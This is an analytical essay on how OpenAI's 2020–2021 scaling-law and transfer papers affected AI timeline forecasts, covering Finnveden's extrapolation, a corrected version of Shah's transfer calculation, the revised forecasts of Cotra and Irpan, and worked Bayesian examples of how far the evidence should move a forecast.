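One quantitative forecast used the October paper within two months. In December 2020, *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (Finnveden, 2020) plotted the benchmark scores of eight GPT-3 models against each model's loss and extended the trends. It used the formulas of Kaplan and colleagues to estimate the loss at larger scales.

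Finnveden used results from Henighan and colleagues in two steps of the method. Their curves supported the assumption that reducible loss improves steadily with compute, and that benchmark scores therefore would too. Their explanation of the conflict between the compute and data laws supported switching formulas at about a trillion parameters. Beyond that size, Finnveden assumed that a model learns all it can from a single pass through the data, and used the more pessimistic formula, in which data has to grow faster.

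By this method, near-perfect scores would require at least 1,000 times more compute, which would cost about $1 billion at 2020 prices. The increase needed was probably 100,000 to 1 million times. Cheaper hardware and better software might lower the cost of that larger increase to between $1 billion and $10 billion within five to ten years. Finnveden thought such a model could automate a good deal of customer service and routine assistance, but probably not most human work.

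The benchmarks approached their maximum at a model size close to Cotra's median for a transformative model, which Finnveden took as some evidence that her median was about right. Because the trends were steady, Finnveden was also less inclined to expect a big surprise from scale alone. The October paper helped make the forecast possible, but the forecast did not move any predicted date earlier.

### Can transfer make long tasks cheap?

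The transfer law had a more direct use in Cotra's framework because of the effective horizon length. Finnveden describes this as the amount of data needed to tell whether a small change to a model has made it better or worse. For GPT-3 it is one token, which a person reads in about a quarter of a second. For mastering a new skill, it could be days of experience. In the framework, the compute for each training example is proportional to the horizon, so training with a horizon ten million times longer takes ten million times as much compute.

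Cotra's range of horizons covers about nine orders of magnitude, so anything that lets a developer avoid long-horizon training could greatly shorten the forecast. One way might be to pre-train on short tasks, such as predicting text, and then fine-tune on a few long ones. Soon after the transfer paper appeared, Shah used the transfer law to estimate the saving in a comment on Cotra's report. *How do scaling laws work for fine-tuning?*, a LessWrong discussion from April 2021, attributes the calculation to "Rohin", who also calls it "my calculation".

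Shah assumed a model with 3 × 10^14 parameters that needs 10^13 examples, and two tasks, one with a horizon 10^7 times as long as the other. If training on the short task takes compute M, training on the long task from scratch takes 10^7 M. Shah proposed making the model c times larger so that it would gain more from pre-training and need fewer examples of the long task.

1. A model c times larger needs c^0.8 times as much pre-training data, so pre-training costs c^1.8 M.
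2. Nearly all of the 10^13 examples should come from transfer. Setting D_T to 10^13 in the law for English text and Python gives the number of long examples still needed, D_F ≈ 7.74 × 10^17 · c^−2.1.
3. The full set of 10^13 long examples costs 10^7 M, so this smaller number costs 7.74 × 10^11 · c^−2.1 M.

The total is therefore

M · (c^1.8 + 7.74 × 10^11 · c^−2.1)

A larger c raises the first term and lowers the second. The total is lowest at c = 1,163, where it is about 6 × 10^5 M, or about a sixteenth of what training from scratch would take. Shah had already expected a reduction of a couple of orders of magnitude and concluded, "my timelines don't change much".

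The third step leaves something out. Enlarging the model also makes every fine-tuning step c times more expensive. A participant in the April discussion gives the usual rule, about 6N operations for each example, and it applies to fine-tuning as well as to pre-training. With this factor, the total becomes

M · (c^1.8 + 7.74 × 10^11 · c^−1.1)

On this recalculation, the minimum compute is about 4.7 × 10^7 M, at c ≈ 10^4. This is more than four times the compute needed to train from scratch, so there is no saving. At Shah's value of c, it would be 33 times as much. Keeping the model the same size would take less compute, and the same law then puts the benefit of pre-training at about 13%.

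The corrected figure is no more reliable as a forecast than the original. With the coefficients for pre-training on text and code together, the corrected minimum is 3.9 × 10^6 M, a saving of about 2.5 times. Shah called the calculation "super bogus" because there was no reason to expect the constants for Python to apply to a transformative task, and different constants could change the result completely. Shah also doubted that the law would hold for such large models. At c = 1,163, the model would have about 3.5 × 10^17 parameters, about eight orders of magnitude more than any model in the transfer experiments.

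The factor of 10^7 is uncertain too. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, a later LessWrong post, argues that the multiplier for horizon length is hard to estimate even if data should grow in proportion to model size. A researcher can estimate it either by fitting a scaling law to the task, which takes many careful experiments, or by reasoning about how long the task's feedback takes to arrive.

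The corrected version still saves a lot of long-horizon data. At its minimum, the model needs about 3 × 10^9 long examples instead of 10^13. A developer with plenty of compute and very little long-horizon data might accept that trade. But Cotra's forecast depends on when compute becomes affordable, and the transfer law, used this way, gives no clear reason to expect an earlier date.

The April discussion began with the frozen language model of Lu and colleagues. The questioner wondered whether retraining only about 0.1% of the parameters meant a thousandfold saving in training data. Shah guessed that it mostly did, but thought the finding "mostly irrelevant to timelines" because a developer would still have to pay for pre-training, and the resulting models were probably no better than much smaller ones trained from scratch. Another participant doubted that part of the result would hold up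 under careful tuning, and Rothermel and colleagues soon showed that the main comparison failed this test.

### The revised dates of Cotra and Irpan

Irpan and Cotra, the two forecasters who had published dates before October 2020, both later published new ones. Cotra's median comes from Stein-Perlman (2022), *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*. Their forecasts are not directly comparable, because Irpan's is for a system that can do nearly all valuable work and Cotra's is for transformative AI.

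| Forecast | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Irpan, 2015 | 2045 | 2050 |
| Irpan, August 2020 | 2035 | 2045 |
| Irpan, January 2024 | 2028 | 2045 |
| Cotra, 2020 | about 2032 | about 2050 |
| Cotra, August 2022 | about 2026 | 2040 |

Cotra's most important change was to lower the bar for what a model would need to do. She had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially in science. By 2022 she thought automating most machine-learning research would be enough, because this would speed up the rest. She also came to think that the first such models might not need to learn new skills efficiently, which made short-horizon training more plausible. Her other headings cover language models scaled up to about the size of a brain, growing investment in research, the continued success of scaling, unexpectedly fast progress on some benchmarks, and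 an underestimate of how much compute a dollar bought in 2020.

None of these headings concerns images, video or the transfer law. The closest is the continued success of scaling, which Cotra calls only a modest update because her model had already assumed it. The transfer law would have been most relevant to her discussion of scaled-up language models, where she suggests that a developer might follow pre-training with reinforcement learning that needs many orders of magnitude less data. She presents this as a plausible scenario and does not derive it from a fitted law, though Shah had tried to quantify the same kind of assumption about transfer.

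The Chinchilla results, which corrected the rule for model size, pushed Cotra's forecast the other way, toward a later date. She bases model size on the brain and holds it fixed, so a rule that requires more data for a given size increases the compute needed for training. Several readers found it odd that a discovery about how to train models with less compute should delay the forecast, but the delay follows from her method. A forecaster who fixed the target loss instead would have moved the date closer.

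In 2024, Irpan moved the 10% date earlier, mainly because scaling had kept working and had produced products people would pay for. Irpan now attributed about 80% of progress to compute. The post discusses the scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues and those of Hoffmann and colleagues, and Irpan judges that the newer ones had made little difference to timelines. It does not mention the OpenAI papers on other domains or on transfer. Irpan returns to the 2020 argument that one Transformer might handle text, images and sound, and cites systems such as Gemini and GPT-4V, which could by then take images as input.

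A later assessment suggests that Cotra's forecast was further off on algorithmic progress than on transfer. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) finds that she was close on spending and the price of compute, but assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, when the real figure was about 200%. Over five years, 30% a year compounds to a factor of 3.7 and 200% to a factor of 243, which is about 65 times as large. That difference is four times the saving Shah originally calculated from transfer.

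### Amodei's conviction came before the study

Of the people discussed here, Dario Amodei, who led research at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, has the closest connection to the October paper. Its list of contributions credits him with having "advocated for a broad study of scaling laws for generative modeling". In a 2024 interview with Fridman (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*), he recalled that images, video, mathematics and the conversions between text and images "all had the same pattern" as language.

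By his own account, though, he was convinced well before then. He told Fridman that he first noticed the effect of scale in speech recognition at Baidu in late 2014 and wondered whether it was a quirk of speech. He became convinced sometime between 2014 and 2017, the year he saw the first GPT model. In *Improving AI* (Amodei and Midha, 2023), a conversation published a year earlier, he gave a later date, saying "the moment was actually GPT-2 in 2019". In 2026 he told Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that he still held the hypothesis he had written down in 2017, but that in 2019 he had put its chances at about 50%.

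Amodei's recollections are not quite consistent, and he heads a company whose business depends on scaling. But every date he gives is earlier than October 2020. His belief in scale probably helped bring about the study of other domains, so the study is unlikely to have caused that belief.

Amodei tells Midha he was also surprised that GPT-3 could write simple Python, although only about 0.1% to 1% of its training data was Python and nobody had made an effort to collect it. In the transfer paper, Hernandez and colleagues investigated a similar effect and concluded that most of it came from English. Amodei drew the more practical lesson that a developer could get much better results by adding code and compute.

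He based his dates on other evidence. He told Fridman that extrapolation pointed to very powerful AI by 2026 or 2027, extending a rough progression in skill from high-school student to undergraduate to PhD. He also cited a test of real software engineering tasks, on which the best score had risen from 3% or 4% to about 50% in ten months. He told Patel there was a 90% chance that what he calls "a country of geniuses in a data center" would exist within ten years. By then he based part of his confidence on reinforcement learning, where he reported the same steady gains from longer training that he had seen in pre-training.

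## How far the results support shorter timelines

The scaling results can shorten a timeline only as part of a longer argument, which has five premises:

1. Loss follows the same law in every domain.
2. One architecture and one loss function are enough for all of them.
3. A lower loss brings useful ability.
4. Transfer puts tasks with little data within reach.
5. Developers will soon have enough compute.

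The OpenAI papers of 2020 and 2021 give good evidence about the scaling law and the transformer architecture, less about ability and transfer, and none about the supply of compute.

### The same law in every domain

Henighan and colleagues fitted one formula to every kind of data they tried, and other groups found smooth improvement with other networks and tasks. Researchers are still finding scaling laws in new domains. *Predict before you train* (2026) reports one for models of particle-physics data, based on 136 training runs and checked against five models not used in the fit.

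The main objection is that this curve is easy to produce. A small Transformer trained on random walks produces it, as does a learner that only memorises. Villalobos also lists exceptions, including one study in which loss fell exponentially with the amount of data and another in which small-scale results could not predict later breaks in the curve.

A forecaster can accept most of these objections, because the argument for shorter timelines needs only continued improvement with scale, not a universal formula. If loss fell exponentially, which is faster than a power law, the argument would be stronger. Unpredictable breaks are a more serious problem because they could stop a trend before it reaches a useful level. There is good evidence for a modest version of the premise, that loss keeps falling over the ranges tested, at a rate that has to be measured separately for each domain.

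### One architecture and one loss

Henighan and colleagues had to change the Transformer so little between domains that they suggested many abilities might lie on a spectrum and emerge gradually with greater scale. Machine-learning researchers often look instead for a specific weakness and alter the model or algorithm to fix it.

Progress since then has depended heavily on other changes. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) tracks the best score on an index that combines many benchmarks. That score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. More than half of the recent pace is therefore associated with a kind of training that the 2020 scaling laws do not describe.

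The measured scaling laws relate model size, compute and the amount of data to the loss on more data of the same kind. People now also use "scaling" to mean better data, longer reinforcement learning and more computation per answer. All of these have worked, but a curve fitted to pre-training loss is not evidence for any of them, so the 2020 laws do not show that "scaling works" in this wider sense.

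Even in pre-training, making a network bigger is not enough without tuning its training settings. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to language models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on models with up to 268 million. They varied how many combinations of training settings they tried at each scale. With 4 or 16 combinations, they found no usable law. With 64 the law was visible but imprecise, and only with 256 was it accurate. The law describes well-tuned models, so researchers who fail to find one may just have tuned their models poorly. Larger models were easier to tune. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

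Reasoning models are still mostly Transformers that began with next-token prediction, and the choice of architecture may not matter much. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) studied how a language model's loss on one dataset relates to its loss on others. Changing the pre-training data altered this relationship, but switching from Llama, a Transformer, to Mamba, a different type of network, had little effect. It is therefore reasonable to believe that a few general-purpose architectures will be enough, given the right data and further training. This helps a forecaster less than the original premise did, because finding the right data and training takes research, and nobody can project the progress of research from chip sales.

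### From lower loss to useful ability

The ImageNet experiment is the best evidence in the 2020 paper that lower loss leads to greater ability. Henighan and colleagues concluded from it that trends in loss "translate into advantages in practical capabilities", which is a broad conclusion to draw from one labelled task outside language.

Lourie and colleagues found in 2025 that ability often improves unevenly as loss falls. On the tasks that did not follow a linear scaling law, performance got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, or showed no clear trend. Small choices could also reverse a comparison. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, models trained on one web collection looked better than models trained on another when the researchers measured loss on web text, but worse when they measured it on program code.

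Loss is an even worse guide for comparing models from different developers. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, ranked 18 reasoning models on six hard tests of mathematics, science, programming and professional knowledge. The rank correlation between loss on ordinary web text and test performance was only 0.36, where 1 would be a perfect match. It rose to 0.81 when they instead measured how well each model predicted the steps of solutions written by stronger models. One likely reason is that web text contains far more everyday writing than advanced mathematics, so a model can lower its average loss a lot without getting much better at proofs.

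These findings damage the premise less than they seem to, because the models differed in their training data or later training. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, kept the data, tokenizer and architecture fixed. Models with equal losses then performed equally well on a range of tasks, even when they differed in size and were trained on different amounts of data. Lourie and colleagues (2026) call this the perplexity-capability correspondence (perplexity is another way of expressing loss). It holds even for abilities that nobody can predict in advance.

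Du and colleagues found that some abilities appeared only once a model's loss fell below a threshold, and they could not predict these abilities by extrapolating from models with higher loss. A developer who lowers the loss while keeping the same data can expect a more able model, but may not know which abilities will appear or when.

Direct forecasts of test scores have had some success. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped the loss and fitted

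−log Q = A / C^α

where Q is accuracy, adjusted for guessing on multiple-choice tests, C is training compute, and A and α are constants for each test. They fitted the formula to smaller models and predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times more compute. On 12 tests the average error was 2 percentage points, though it was 5.6 on the GSM8K word problems.

The training compute of leading models grows about fivefold a year, so a factor of 6.7 is little more than a year of growth. According to Krajewski and colleagues, OpenAI extrapolated further, predicting GPT-4's average log pass rate on a programming test from models trained with 1,000 times less compute, which is over four years of growth. But that was a single test, and performance on some individual problems did not improve steadily.

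More flexible methods may help where simple formulas fail. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a network on the past results of public models to predict accuracy on 66 tasks, with an average error of 2.0%, compared with 3.6% for a standard curve. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates the score a developer could reach with a given pre-training budget after further training.

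Outside language, the particle-physics study found that models with lower pre-training loss were consistently better at rejecting background events after fine-tuning. It notes that this does not show that loss predicts performance on arbitrary new physics questions. More generally, lower loss is good evidence of greater ability on tasks close to the training data, but much weaker evidence of ability to do the varied work required of a transformative system.

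### Tasks with little data

Hernandez and colleagues motivated their study by noting that some systems need enormous amounts of experience. OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota, practised for the equivalent of more than 10,000 years. Few real jobs offer nearly that much practice, so anyone forecasting AI that can do most work has to assume a good deal of transfer.

The transfer law suggests that larger models could make up for missing data, but it was derived only from English and Python. Barnett's results on five datasets are a reason for caution. More pre-training helped at a similar rate on all five, with exponents from 0.61 to 0.76, but the transfer gap varied a lot, so the point where more pre-training stopped helping did too.

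Barnett also argues that the complexity of a task may matter less than the supply of data. Language is extremely complex, yet AI learned to translate and classify text because the internet holds so much of it. That would make work that leaves a written record easier to automate than work that does not, such as most manual labour.

Larger models may narrow the gap, though Barnett did not test this. Developers can also create data, especially for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Neither reply is based on a measured law of transfer, and this is the premise that the 2021 results support least.

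### Enough compute, soon

Scaling laws describe how performance improves with compute, not how much compute will be available. They influence supply indirectly, because a predictable return makes a large investment easier to justify.

The strongest objection to relying on compute is that each increase improves results so little. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* defines accuracy as one divided by the loss and finds that it rises extremely little as resources are added. The philosopher Toby Ord made the same point to 80,000 Hours, citing the millionfold increase in compute needed to halve the total loss on text.

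But the compute used to train leading language models has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020, according to Epoch AI. With an exponent of 0.05, that increase lowers the total loss by 37%. With the exponent of 0.16 that Barkeshli and colleagues got by allowing for a floor, it lowers the reducible loss by 77%. At the same rate of growth, a millionfold increase would take less than nine years.

It is doubtful that this rate can last. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows only 2.5-fold a year, half as fast as the compute used in the largest training runs. Epoch AI says the top laboratories still use only part of the world's AI compute, so their compute can grow faster than the world total for a while. Once they hold a much larger share, their growth will depend more on how quickly the world adds chips, and spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a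 year.

Longer training runs have also accounted for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Epoch AI separately estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, and that leading developers will reach this limit around 2027. They could respond by using more chips at once. If growth slowed to 2.5-fold a year, the next thousandfold increase would take about seven and a half years instead of a little over four. That would push back the date in a forecast based on compute but not invalidate the forecast, and better algorithms could offset some of the delay.

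### Four results from one laboratory

The fits for images, video, captioned images and mathematics are closely connected, so they provide weaker evidence for a general law than four independent studies would. Henighan ran the image and video experiments and maintained the code for running and analysing experiments. Kaplan ran the mathematics experiments and led the data analysis. The image, video and mathematics models were essentially identical apart from the length of their input sequences, and the team fitted the same formula to all of them. Henighan also maintained the code for the transfer study.

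Using one design was the right way to test whether one design is enough, but it weakens the results as evidence for a general law, as the rule for model size showed.

Philosophers of science have studied how strongly such agreement supports a hypothesis. Osimani and Landes's *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis* describes a common model in which a result depends on whether the hypothesis is true and whether the source of the result is reliable. Results from one research group share a source, so if that source is unreliable, all of them are.

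Suppose, as an invented example, that a sound method finds a smooth curve 90% of the time if smooth scaling is general and 30% of the time if it is not. Suppose also that each method has a 20% chance of being faulty, in which case it always gives a smooth curve. The strength of the evidence is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the results are if smooth scaling is general than if it is not. Four smooth curves from four separate methods have a combined ratio of about 19. Four from one shared method have a ratio of about 3.5, and the fourth adds nothing, because a faulty method would also give four smooth curves.

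The OpenAI results do not amount to four independent confirmations, although independent evidence is not always better. Osimani and Landes show that repeating a study with the same set-up can sometimes confirm a hypothesis more than a different study would, depending on how informative each set-up is. Claveau and Grenier conclude that the preference for varied evidence is at best a rule of thumb.

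### A worked example

How much should such evidence move a forecast? All the numbers here are illustrative. Let the hypothesis be that smooth scaling is general, and suppose a reader gives it a probability of 0.7 before seeing the results. The reader puts the chance of transformative AI by some date at 40% if the hypothesis is true and 25% if it is false. With h as the probability of the hypothesis, the forecast is

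0.25 + 0.15h

which is 35.5% at the start.

If the four results are fully dependent and together have a likelihood ratio of 3, the odds on the hypothesis rise from 7:3 to 7:1, so h becomes 0.875 and the forecast 38.1%. If the results were independent, with a ratio of 3 each, the combined ratio would be 81, h would be 0.995 and the forecast would be 39.9%.

No evidence for the hypothesis, however strong, can take this reader above 40%. The most the forecast can rise is the gap between 40% and 25%, multiplied by the reader's remaining doubt of 0.3, or 4.5 percentage points. A reader who began with more doubt, or saw a wider gap, would move further:

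| Initial probability of the hypothesis | Chance of transformative AI if true / if false | Forecast before | After four dependent results | After four independent results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 40% / 25% | 35.5% | 38.1% | 39.9% |
| 0.2 | 40% / 25% | 28.0% | 31.4% | 39.3% |
| 0.7 | 60% / 10% | 45.0% | 53.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.2 | 60% / 10% | 20.0% | 31.4% | 57.6% |

Dependence makes little difference for the reader in the top row, who was nearly convinced already, but a difference of 26 points for the reader in the bottom row.

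### Who should have moved, and how far

One reason for a large update is how uncertain the outcome was in mid-2020. A ratio of 3 may be too low for someone who shared Irpan's worry that language might be a special case.

The results could also be far from the expectations of anyone who had thought each field would need its own breakthrough. If one design works for all of them, each improvement in hardware or training software helps every field. Later events partly support those who greatly shortened their timelines. By Todd's count, nearly everyone underestimated the progress that followed, but much of that progress came from reinforcement learning and other methods outside the 2020 laws.

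One argument for a small update is that a well-informed reader already knew about Baidu's power laws and image GPT, so a prior of 0.7 was reasonable and perhaps low. Another is that smooth loss curves are likely even if the networks share no general ability, which lowers the likelihood ratio.

The gap may also be narrow, because a general scaling law does not determine how loss relates to useful work, how far transfer reaches or how much compute will be available. Smooth scaling curves can even push a forecast later. For example, someone who had expected a sudden leap in reasoning at some model size should have given less weight to the earliest dates after seeing smooth curves for mathematics.

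For readers who had followed the field, a small update toward shorter timelines, of a few percentage points, seems right. An update of ten points or more made sense for people who expected long timelines mainly because they doubted that the language results would carry over to other domains. Those who doubted that prediction leads to useful work, or that robots would ever have enough data, had little reason to update, because the OpenAI papers barely tested either doubt.
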